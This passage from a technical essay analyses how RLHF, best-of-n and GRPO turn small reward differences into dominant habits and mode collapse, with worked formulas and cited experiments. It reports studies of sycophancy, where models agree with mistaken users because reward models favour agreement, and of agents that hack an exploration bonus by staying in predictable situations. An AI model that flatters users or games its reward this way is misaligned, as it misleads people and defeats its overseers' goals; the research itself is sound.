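Researchers sometimes rule out this possibility by assumption. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) splits a reward model's score into an underlying reward and a bias that depends only on a characteristic such as length. To estimate the bias, the method assumes that the underlying reward is, on average, unrelated to length. Any tendency of longer answers to score higher therefore counts as bias, even where the longer answers are better.

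But even a real preference may not be shared by everyone. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favor jokes and informal language, while raters in two other datasets rate them lower. When LMArena users voted against a refusal, they often chose a toxic answer, whereas raters in one of those two datasets preferred models to deflect unethical requests. A developer who mixes such datasets trains the reward model on a compromise that may suit none of these groups.

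Preferences in the data can also be much weaker than the habits they are supposed to justify. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen answers average 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, which is little evidence that raters wanted long answers. Similarly, if answers with lists win 60% of comparisons, raters preferred the answer without a list in the other 40%. Each rater was choosing between two answers to one prompt, so these choices don't establish how many of a model's answers should contain a list.

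## Why does a small reward gap turn into a large gap in frequency?

If lists win 60% of comparisons and appear in half of the reference policy's answers, training with a β of 0.1 can put them in 98% of answers. This happens because the policy that maximizes the KL-regularized objective depends exponentially on the reward divided by β, so a small β makes the exponent large.

### The best policy

For each prompt, the objective has exactly one best policy:

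π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β · ln(π*/π_ref) + β · ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns its value for any policy π into

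β · ln Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, where the reference policy is the prior and exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence from the reward. They point out that without the penalty, mode collapse would occur even with a perfect reward model. The penalty prevents complete collapse, but its effect weakens as β shrinks.

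Now suppose that an answer's reward is its quality plus a bonus Δ if it contains a certain word, and that quality has the same distribution with and without the word. If the word has prevalence p in the reference policy, the answers containing it have a total weight of p · exp(Δ/β) · M, where M is the average of exp(quality/β). The other answers have a total weight of (1 − p) · M. Dividing one by the other cancels M and leaves

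new odds = old odds · exp( Δ / β )

where the odds are the ratio of answers with the word to answers without it. The variance of quality has dropped out, and the reward share with it. At a given β, two words with the same Δ get the same multiplier, even if one accounts for 0.5% of the variance in reward and the other for 50%.

The word in the earlier example appeared in 2% of answers, which gives odds of 0.0204, and had a reward gap of 0.5. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is e⁵, or 148, which raises the odds to 3.03 and the prevalence to 75%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β. Its last two columns show how much of the best policy's KL divergence comes from the word and how much from quality, if quality follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1.

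| β | Odds multiplied by | Prevalence of the word | KL for the word (nats) | KL for quality (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.3% | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.3% | 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 20% | 0.3 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 75% | 2.4 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.8% | 3.9 | 200 |

The odds multiplier can also be written in terms of a feature's win rate w. Since Δ = ln( w / (1 − w) ), the multiplier is w/(1 − w) raised to the power 1/β. One labeler's choice is weak evidence in favor of a feature, but at β = 0.1 the best policy weights it as if ten independent labelers had all made the same choice.

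For lists with a win rate of 60%, the multiplier at β = 0.1 is 1.5¹⁰, or 58, so a prevalence of 50% rises to 98%. At β = 1, the prevalence would rise to 60%, which matches the win rate only because lists started at 50%. Lists that started at 2% would reach only 3%, so the policy would still mostly reflect the reference policy. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) traces a bias in RLHF to this dependence on the reference policy. In some cases, the bias can turn a divided preference into a 100% to 0% split, which the paper calls preference collapse.

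### Why better answers do not crowd out the word

In this example, at β = 0.1, training raises average quality by 10 standard deviations, which adds 50 nats of KL divergence. The word adds another 2.4 nats and raises the average reward by 0.37. Quality thus accounts for about 95% of the divergence and 96% of the gain in reward, so by these measures training does optimize each source of reward roughly in proportion to its size.

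But a KL divergence of 2.4 nats from the starting model is enough to put the word in three-quarters of the answers. A property that an answer either has or lacks can become common with little divergence. The amount follows from the two-outcome calculation shown earlier for "Certainly!", and it is highest when every answer has the property. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that, for rewards that take only two values, this maximum is −ln p nats, where p is the starting prevalence. The maximum is ln(1/0.02) = 3.9 nats for a word that starts in 2% of answers and 13.8 nats for a word that starts in one answer in a million.

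Instead of capping total divergence, the penalty also subtracts β from the reward for each nat, however far the policy has already diverged. Adding the word therefore doesn't reduce quality, as long as the two are independent.

The 50-nat figure is much less realistic than the 75%. It assumes that quality follows a bell curve indefinitely, so that the policy can find answers ten standard deviations above the average. The reference policy would write an answer that good about once in 10²³ attempts. Real reward models have a maximum score, and they become unreliable long before a policy reaches such extremes. The odds formula holds for any distribution of quality that is the same with and without the word.

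A more serious problem is that training may stop well short of the best policy. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. If a developer stops at 10 nats, the best policy at that distance is the one that is optimal for a β of about 0.23. Under that policy, quality rises by 4.4 standard deviations and the word appears in 16% of answers, still eight times its original rate.

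When the distance is fixed like this, the reward share matters again. If the distance is K nats and nearly all of it comes from changes in quality, the word's log odds rise by about (Δ/σ) · √(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of quality. The word is therefore amplified less when quality varies more. But the reward share depends on the square of Δ/σ, so cutting the share to a quarter only halves the rise in log odds.

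Some evidence supports the Gaussian calculation at moderate distances. The calculation predicts that average reward rises in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and Korbak and colleagues cite RLHF experiments in which this was approximately true throughout training. They had no explanation for it.

### Rare answers and equal rewards

The same reasoning applies to individual answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare the probabilities of any two answers under the best policy:

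ln( π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) ) = ln( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

Suppose two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the higher-reward answer becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as the other, a ratio they give as 2.6 × 10⁴³. A reward model can hardly be accurate enough for a difference of 0.1 to justify a ratio that large.

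A rare answer overtakes a common one when its reward advantage exceeds β times the difference between their log probabilities. In one of the paper's simulations, the rarer of two good answers had a reward of 1.0 and a log probability of −5.95, while the more common one had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of −4.05. They should therefore swap places at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, they swapped between 0.15 and 0.10.

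A feature that starts in a fraction p of answers ends up in half of them when its reward gap is β · ln((1 − p)/p). At β = 0.1, the required gap is 0.39 for a word that starts in 2% of answers, 0.69 for a word that starts in one answer per thousand, and 1.38 for a word that starts in one per million. The last word is 20,000 times rarer than the first but needs only 3.5 times the gap, so initial rarity does little to keep a word from becoming a tic.

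If two answers have equal rewards, the second term in the formula is zero and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same at every β. This is usual in mathematics training, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. If one correct solution is 90 times as common as another, it will still be 90 times as common under the best policy. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change the ratio between the two correct solutions.

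GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which it already favored before this training. The formula predicts that the two numbers keep their original ratio, though the researchers present this result as support for their analysis. The formula also cannot explain the runs that ended with only 2s, because the best policy never favors the initially less likely of two equally rewarded answers. Something in the learning process must have added to the collapse.

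Some researchers have blamed the direction of the KL penalty and proposed swapping the two policies in it. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that some GRPO code may have estimated the swapped version by accident. They show that the swapped penalty leads to a different best policy but that this policy can be just as concentrated. If the word in the example were the only source of reward, its prevalence at β = 0.1 would be 80% under the swapped penalty, slightly higher than under the usual one.

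### How a taste for typical text sharpens the policy

A preference for typical text is different from a fixed bonus, because the bonus grows with the answer's probability. Zhang and colleagues model it by adding α · ln π_base(y|x) to an answer's usefulness. Suppose, as a simplification, that the reference policy assigns the same probabilities as the pretrained model π_base. Putting their reward into the formula for the best policy then gives

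π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( usefulness / β )

where ∝ means "proportional to". Among equally useful answers, the policy now raises each probability to the power 1 + α/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. If α is positive, the exponent exceeds 1, so common answers gain at the expense of rare ones.

Developers can also produce this effect deliberately. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes training with a reference policy whose probabilities are first raised to a chosen power. Even without a reward, this training produces a model that samples from the sharpened distribution, which is similar to lowering the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its choices are).

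The effect of typicality depends heavily on the length of the answer, because the measured α has to be scaled down for longer answers, as explained earlier. A one-token answer needs no scaling, so with the estimated α of 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Four equally useful one-token answers that start at 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would end up at 87%, 13%, 0.8% and 0.01%. This assumes that raters prefer typical answers as strongly for single tokens as for the much longer answers in HelpSteer, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

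For an answer of 200 tokens, α should be about 0.003, so the exponent is only 1.03 at β = 0.1. If two equally useful answers of this length differ in log probability by 0.1 per token, or 20 nats in total, the more typical one gains a further factor of 1.8 over the other at β = 0.1 and about 300 at β = 0.01. Unless β is very small, typicality bias can therefore explain why a model keeps giving the same short answer better than why its long answers share a uniform style.

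### When quality and the feature go together

In practice quality is seldom independent of a feature. Answers that agree with a mistaken user, for example, are less accurate. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula that allows for any such relationship. For a feature f that equals 1 when an answer has it and 0 otherwise, their theorem in the notation used here is

new prevalence − p = Cov( f, exp(r/β) ) / Z = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

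Cov is the covariance across the reference policy's answers to a prompt, and it is positive if the feature tends to occur where exp(r/β) is high. m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among answers with and without the feature. Optimization multiplies the feature's odds by m₁/m₀, so prevalence rises if m₁ is larger than m₀ and falls if it is smaller. This factor equals exp(Δ/β) when the rest of the reward has the same distribution in both groups.

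When β is large, the exponential is nearly linear, and the change in prevalence is approximately p(1 − p)/β times the difference between the two groups' average rewards. This difference is not adjusted for other features of the answers, so lists will spread even if they add no reward themselves, provided the reference policy tends to put them in its better answers.

The straight-line approximation also shows why a small reward share seems harmless at first. For the word in the example, it predicts a prevalence of only 12% at β = 0.1 instead of 75%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, as 1/β increases, prevalence rises at a rate equal to the covariance of the feature and the reward under the new policy, not the reference. In the example this rate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is now the current prevalence, so it is tiny while the word is rare and grows as the word spreads. The rate is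 13 times as high at a prevalence of 50% as at 2%, so extrapolating from an early measurement of the feature's effect will greatly underestimate the later rise.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the rewards. If no two answers tie, it multiplies an answer's probability by n · U^(n−1), where U is the fraction of the reference policy's answers that score no higher. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves this. Since U is at most 1, best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as probable as it was under the reference policy.

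*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a slightly tighter limit from the fact that an answer can win only if it is among the n samples. The same reasoning applies to features. A word with prevalence p appears in at least one of n samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so its prevalence among the winners can't exceed that. For a word that starts at 2%, the limit is 28% with 16 samples and 73% with 64, no matter how large the reward gap is.

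A word with a small gap stays far below these limits because answers containing it usually lose to a better answer. With Δ = 0.5 and Gaussian quality, it would appear in about 4% of the winners with 16 samples and in nearly 6% with 64. Selection is also much weaker than optimization at a small β. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples and 3.2 for 64. Moving as far from the reference as the best policy does at β = 0.1 in the Gaussian example would take about 10²³ samples.

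Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-n changes a feature's prevalence by n · Cov(f, U^(n−1)), where U is the reward's rank. The formula for the KL-regularized objective has the same structure, but with the exponential in place of the power of the rank. Both methods therefore favor features that are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers.

### Does the reward gap predict the drift?

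Shapira and colleagues tested this for sycophancy. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from a mistaken user, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they instructed the model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They then scored the answers with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward.

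They then split the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher and ran best-of-n with a model that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning. This time they didn't tell the model whether to agree. As n grew, the winning answers became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest.

Best-of-n selects answers by reward, so it should favor whatever the reward model favors. More usefully, the reward gap measured on answers that a different model was instructed to write also predicted how spontaneous answers changed. The experiment tested only the direction of the change, not its size. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned one across all prompts. That comparison is weaker evidence for the theory, because agreement earned less reward on most of the prompts, so the reward gaps alone don't explain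 the overall rise in sycophancy.

### When a feature does not spread

Preference optimization multiplies a feature's odds, so it can't raise the frequency of a feature that the reference policy never produces, and it can barely raise the frequency of one that already appears in nearly every answer. Shapira and colleagues note that amplification practically disappears when p(1 − p) is close to zero, where p is the feature's frequency under the reference policy. This happens, for example, when a model assigns such high probability to a correct fact that it almost never agrees with a user who gets it wrong.

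β determines how close to zero p(1 − p) must be for the frequency to change little. The word in the example starts with a p(1 − p) of only 0.02 and still reaches 75% of answers at β = 0.1. With the same gap and β, a word that starts in one answer in a million becomes 148 times as common but still appears in only about 0.015% of answers. At β = 0.03, it would appear in 95% of them.

A feature can also become less common if a few answers without it earn very high rewards. Shapira and colleagues give a general example, which the following numbers illustrate. Suppose that half of all answers contain a list and that each of these earns exactly 1. Of the answers without a list, 99% earn 0 and the remaining 1%, perhaps the excellent ones, earn 2. The average reward is much higher with a list, at 1 against 0.02. Optimization with β = 0.5 raises the share of answers with a list to 83%, but with β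 = 0.1 the share falls below 1%. At this lower β, the exponential gives so much weight to the few answers that earn 2 that they receive nearly all of the probability.

The average reward gap therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimization is weak. When optimization is strong, the direction depends on which features the highest-scoring answers have. In the same example, though, rare excellent answers may not keep a habit in check, because a model must sample them during training to learn from them.

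### When the model cannot represent the best policy

All of these formulas assume that the model can assign any probability to any answer. A real network produces text one token at a time and may be unable to match the best policy exactly. Dymetman argues that a small β then drives the model toward a few easily produced answers. A small β puts so much weight on reward that the optimizer will give up variety for even a slight gain. Long before this, researchers suspected that such models might be unable to reproduce the distribution defined by even a simple requirement, such as including a specific word.

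Dymetman demonstrates the problem using sequences of three symbols, each of them 0, 1 or 2. A sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last symbols match, which happens in about 35% of the reference policy's output. Nine of the 27 possible sequences qualify. As β approaches zero, the ideal policy would produce only these nine, in their original proportions. But the trained policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it has no access to the first symbol when it picks the last.

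The policy can still get nearly full reward by repeating one symbol. At β = 0.2 the trained policy gave 97% of its probability to 000, 111 and 222, and at β = 0.1 it gave 97% to 000 alone. The ideal policy would have given about half of its probability to the six sequences with a different symbol in the middle. All nine sequences earned a reward of 1, so repetition earned nothing extra, but it was the only dependable way for this policy to make the first and last symbols match. A feature can therefore become universal because it makes reward easier to obtain, even if the feature itself earns no reward.

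Dymetman compares this outcome with a policy of the same restricted type that stays much closer to the ideal distribution. But only 39% of that policy's sequences match, so the collapsed policy earns far more reward. Large language models are much less restricted than a policy that sees only the previous symbol, and Dymetman describes the link between small β and collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee.

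When Dymetman removed the restriction so that the policy could represent the ideal distribution, training at a small β still led to collapse. Early in training, the strong push toward reward concentrated the policy on a few sequences before it could get close to the ideal distribution. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β largely prevented this, even though the objective was the same.

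## Why does training pick up easy features before better content?

With a small β, the optimal policy uses a slightly rewarded word in nearly every response, but training may stop well before the policy reaches that optimum. How common the word is when training stops depends on how fast it spreads compared with everything else the policy is learning. The policy can learn easy features before better content because real training differs in several ways from the simplest model of learning, in which better content comes first by a wide margin.

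### How prevalence grows

Suppose that training raises each answer's log probability at a rate equal to its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. The answer then gains probability at a rate of π(y) times its advantage. Adding this up over all answers that contain a certain word gives the growth of the word's prevalence p:

dp/dt = p · (r₁ − r̄)

Here r₁ is the average reward of answers with the word and r̄ is the average reward of all answers. If quality is the same with and without the word, r₁ − r̄ equals (1 − p)Δ, so

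dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ

The share of answers containing the word follows an S-shaped curve. It grows slowly while the word is rare, because few sampled answers contain it. Growth is fastest at 50% and slows again near 100%, when few sampled answers lack the word. A word that starts in 2% of answers and has a reward gap of 0.5 is in 13% of them after 4 units of time, 53% after 8, 89% after 12 and 98% after 16. One unit is the time an answer with a steady advantage of 1 takes to become 2.7 times as probable relative to an average answer.

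Behind the S-curve is a straight line: the word's log odds rise by Δ per unit of time. After t units, the policy is the same as the best policy for β = 1/t. Adding a KL penalty bends the line:

log odds = initial log odds + (Δ/β) · (1 − e^(−βt))

The penalty has no effect at first, when the policy and the reference are identical, but it gradually comes to balance the reward. With β = 0.1, the word appears in 24% of answers after 8 units and levels off at 75%.

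Without a penalty, even the smallest reward gap eventually takes a feature to 100%. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, gives the example of a policy that earns 1 for writing "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". Training keeps raising the probability of "wedding". A co-author later came to think RLHF less responsible for mode collapse in language models. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model on four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. After 500 training steps with no KL penalty, the model put all its probability on the best option.

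In the same model of learning, average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. The word in the example contributes Δ · dp/dt = p(1 − p)Δ² to that rate, which is also its part of the variance. A feature's reward share is therefore also its share of the current gain in reward. The word's reward share is 0.5%, so quality supplies 99.5% of the initial improvement.

However, the word spreads at the same rate regardless of how quality is changing. If the policy stops finding better answers, the word accounts for a growing share of the remaining gain.

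### When common answers get larger updates

Ordinary gradient ascent favors common answers more than this idealized update does. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, analyze a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score, or logit, for each outcome. Their theorem gives the change in the ratio between the probabilities of any two outcomes:

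d/dt ln( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where aᵢ is the advantage of outcome i. The idealized update would give aᵢ − aⱼ. The extra factors appear because the policy learns about an outcome only when it samples it, so an outcome that is twice as common receives twice as many updates.

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the theorem gives dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²Δ, which makes the start of the S-curve much flatter. A word that starts in one answer in a million takes 3.5 times as long to reach 50% as a word that starts in 2% of answers under the idealized update, and about 18,000 times as long under the theorem. Initial rarity does little to limit a word's frequency at the optimum, but it can delay the word's rise for a very long time during training. The delay would differ in length in a real network, which has no separate logit for each answer and can learn to use a word more often from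 many different answers.

The theorem also applies to equally good outcomes. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 40%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Both correct answers have the same advantage, so the idealized update would keep their ratio at 2 to 1. According to the theorem, the ratio instead grows to about 8 to 1 by the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, and to about 23 to 1 at 0.1%.

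When outcomes are equally good, collapse onto one of them comes from the way the policy learns. The idealized update also maximizes expected reward, but it preserves the ratio between these outcomes. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that maximizing expected reward makes collapse inevitable, regardless of the optimization algorithm. The collapse also requires that the policy still produce some worse outcomes. In the example, the advantage of a correct answer equals the fraction of wrong answers, so the drift slows as wrong answers disappear and would stop if none were left. Going from 1% wrong answers to 0.1% takes about eight times as long as going from 40% to 1%.

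Experiments have nevertheless produced this kind of collapse. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two end points that gave the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up at the first nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for high entropy. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also reports a toy simulation with three correct outputs, in which the output that was most likely at the start ended up with most of the probability.

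Chance can affect which answer a model ends up favoring. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares the average effect of GRPO to natural selection, and the effect of sampling a limited number of rollouts to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. These random fluctuations shrink as one over the square root of the group size. If every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO gives them all an advantage of zero, so the group produces neither selection nor drift. But when a group also contains a wrong answer, the policy learns to favor whichever correct answers it happened to sample. This could explain the runs by GX-Chen and colleagues in which a model rewarded equally for 1 and 2 ended up producing only 2, the number it had initially favored less.

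### What a KL penalty changes

The equation from Sinha and colleagues doesn't describe training with a KL penalty. They write that it holds regardless of KL regularization "as long as the objective remains expected return", but the penalty changes the objective. The policy then learns from the reward minus β times the log of the factor by which the answer's probability has grown. This effective reward falls as an answer's probability grows, and the policy stops changing when all answers have the same effective reward.

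At that point the policy is the best policy described earlier, which keeps equally rewarded answers in their original ratio. Given enough time, a KL penalty should therefore bring the ratio back to 2 to 1 after it has drifted toward 23 to 1.

In practice the KL penalty may be too weak to matter. For equally good answers, its pull back toward the original ratio is proportional to β, so when β is small, training may end before the ratio recovers. Elsewhere in their paper, Sinha and colleagues make the more defensible claim that KL penalties counteract collapse and make it less severe.

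Their language-model experiment fits this milder version. They trained Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with many valid solutions, using GRPO with a KL penalty. Samples from the trained model contained only 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid solutions to three kinds of puzzles. When they instead divided each reward by how common the outcome was, the samples contained 44%, 90% and 61%. The KL penalty alone did not preserve most of the solutions, but they did not vary its strength, so a larger β might have preserved more.

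*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied both the reward gap and β in three runs with Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. Accuracy leveled off earliest in the run with the largest ratio of gap to β (5,000) and latest in the run with the smallest (200), which also ended with lower accuracy. These runs used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. In versions that do, the size of the reward gap can stop mattering.

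### How GRPO enlarges small differences

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards means a tiny difference in reward can produce the same advantages as a large one. If eight rollouts are equally good but four earn a bonus for containing a list, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, whether the bonus is 0.01 or 1.

When quality has a standard deviation of 1 within the group, dividing by the standard deviation has little effect, and a bonus of 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the advantage. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the rollouts for a prompt are nearly tied. If 5% of prompts are tied and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, answers with and without a list differ in advantage by 2 on the tied prompts and by about 0.01 on the others. The average difference is 0.05 · 2 + 0.95 · 0.01 ≈ 0.11, which is 11 times the bonus, and more than 90%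 of it comes from the tied prompts.

Ties are common when the main reward depends only on whether the answer is right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates, from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems, that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be all right or all wrong. If correctness is the only reward, these tied groups have no effect on training. But if a developer adds even a tiny bonus for format or brevity, every tied group whose rollouts differ on that bonus produces a full-size update based on the bonus alone.

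Bay and Yearick also derive the expected size of the update when the reward has only two values. If the update is divided by the standard deviation, its expected size approaches √(p(1 − p)) in large groups, where p is the fraction of answers with the higher value. Without the division, it is proportional to p(1 − p). They apply this to right and wrong answers, but the algebra is the same for otherwise equal answers with and without a list. If a feature appears in 2% of answers and earns a bonus of 0.01, the exact expected size for groups of eight is 0.050 with the division and 0.00017 without it, so the division makes the update about 300 times as large.

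GRPO enlarges the bonus but not the KL penalty. On a prompt whose answers otherwise always tie, a bonus of any size has the effect of a reward gap of roughly 2 when groups contain eight answers. With the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, a gap of 0.01 would multiply a feature's odds by only 1.3 at the optimum, but a gap of 2 would multiply them by e⁵⁰. A penalty that would easily limit a tiny bonus can therefore have almost no effect once GRPO has enlarged it.

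Large penalties have the opposite problem. *TAP* (2026), which concerns training agents to avoid unsafe actions, shows that if one rollout in a group of G incurs a penalty that dwarfs all other differences, its advantage is −√(G − 1) however large the penalty is, or −2.65 for eight rollouts. Beyond a certain point, increasing the penalty on a tic therefore does nothing more to suppress it.

### Experiments that remove the division

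*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows most clearly that the division can be harmful. Wang used GRPO to train language-model agents on simulated household tasks and gave them a small bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt at the task failed, the bonus was almost the only difference in reward between attempts. Wang tried bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages in these groups were between 7 and 9 in all three runs. (They could be this high because the code computed the standard deviation over every step of every attempt.) The agents learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly, and their success rate fell to 1% or less.

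When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, agents with the bonus succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for agents trained with the division but no bonus. Most of these results come from single runs, but the difference from 1% is far too large to be noise. A random bonus of the same variability, which the agents could not learn to earn, lowered success only to 23.4%, so enlargement alone did not cause the full collapse. The policy must also be able to control the feature, as it can with a word or a list.

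*Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same problem with a mild penalty on long reasoning. When all the rollouts are correct, their rewards differ only slightly, because of the length penalty, but dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages as large as those between right and wrong answers. The paper removes the division for this reason. Dr. GRPO, a method introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), also removes it. Dr. GRPO considerably shortened incorrect answers, but it also removes a division by answer length, so the result doesn't show how much of the change came from removing the standard deviation.

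Evidence from ordinary chat training is more modest. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat answers, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which measures variety, rose from 2.08 to 2.28. But the model had scored 5.28 before training, so the change recovered only about 6% of the lost variety. The paper attributes the benefit to noise in the reward model: when answers are almost equally good, much of the difference between their scores is error, which the division enlarges. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly proves that dividing by the standard deviation makes updates noisier on prompts where rewards vary little.

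Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained an image generator with GRPO on the scores of two reward models. The scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark under one reward model and oversaturated under the other. Images for the same prompt often had nearly identical scores, and image quality deteriorated faster under the reward model whose scores were closer together.

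Their remedy is to replace each image's score with its win rate against the other images in the group. This greatly reduced the darkening, even when they computed the win rates from the same reward model's scores. It is hard to explain that result by saying that training enlarges small differences, because win rates don't reflect the size of differences either. For example, four images with scores of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. After dividing by the standard deviation, the scores and the win rates give exactly the same advantages. Win rates do prevent a single image with an unusually high score from getting an especially large advantage, which may be why they helped. Because Wang and colleagues changed the reward and kept the division, their experiment can't show how much harm the division did.

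### Near-ties in other methods

GRPO with groups of two is the extreme case, because dividing by the group's standard deviation leaves only the sign of the reward difference. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the reward term then amounts to a preference between two answers. Best-of-n also uses only the order of the rewards, and so does DPO when a reward model's scores determine which answers are chosen and rejected.

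Suppose an AI judge scores eight answers in whole numbers, and three tie for the top score. If 30% of answers contain a list and the developer breaks ties at random, the winner will contain a list 30% of the time. With a bonus of 0.001 for lists, the winner will contain one whenever any of the three does, which is 66% of the time. If all eight answers tie, this rises to 94%. Any other positive bonus below one point would have the same effect.

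When scores are finely graded and answers differ in quality, a tiny bonus rarely decides which answer wins. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, an answer with a bonus of 0.01 beats an answer without it only 50.3% of the time. But if one pair in ten is otherwise tied, the win rate of the answer with the bonus rises to 55%. A DPO dataset built from these comparisons would record each narrow win as a full preference.

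PPO does not rescale advantages within each prompt's group. Its implementations often rescale them over a whole batch, so when a prompt's responses have nearly tied rewards, their advantages stay small as long as other prompts in the batch have larger differences.

### One change for many prompts

Another argument is that easy features apply across many prompts. Using more lists is roughly the same change for every prompt, and it can raise the reward on many of them at once. Better content is often specific to a topic. Learning the right date of a battle, for example, does not help a model write a recipe. A training step on any prompt can therefore make lists more common, but few steps improve the answer about the battle.

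In an extreme version of this assumption, improvements in quality never transfer between prompts, while all prompts share a word's logit. With N prompts, the content for each one then receives only 1/N as many updates as the word. The word with a 0.5% reward share would supply more of the initial gain in reward than quality does once there were more than about 200 prompts. With the 31,000 prompts of InstructGPT's final stage, it would supply 99% of that gain.

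One could test the argument directly by computing how a style reward and a correctness reward would each change the model's weights on many prompts, then checking which reward's changes are more consistent across prompts. None of the experiments described here did this. Style changes are plausibly more consistent, but this remains a conjecture.

The closest evidence comes from *Echo Chamber*, in which Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained small language models from scratch on mathematics data whose solutions came in several recognizable formats, such as two styles of computer code and ordinary prose. They then used PPO to train the models on grade-school math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Within the first pass through the problems, almost all the models' answers came to use a single format. Accuracy also improved most during this period. With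 a KL penalty ten times as strong, some answers remained in another format.

Format changed early, but its share of the reward was not tiny, because the models were much more accurate in some formats than in others. Switching to a better format was a quick way to get more answers right. The format that became dominant was usually the one that was most accurate at the start, even when another was more common. In one run, a format that began with a 28% share displaced one that began with 62%. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the rival format in pretraining, the less accurate format became dominant, and overall accuracy fell.

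The choice of quotation marks is a better example of an easy feature. One model, pretrained on a single format, initially used both single and double quotation marks around the descriptive text in its code. During PPO training it settled on one kind, although the choice doesn't affect the answer a program computes. It could have done so because that kind tended to appear in correct solutions, or because the more common kind received more updates.

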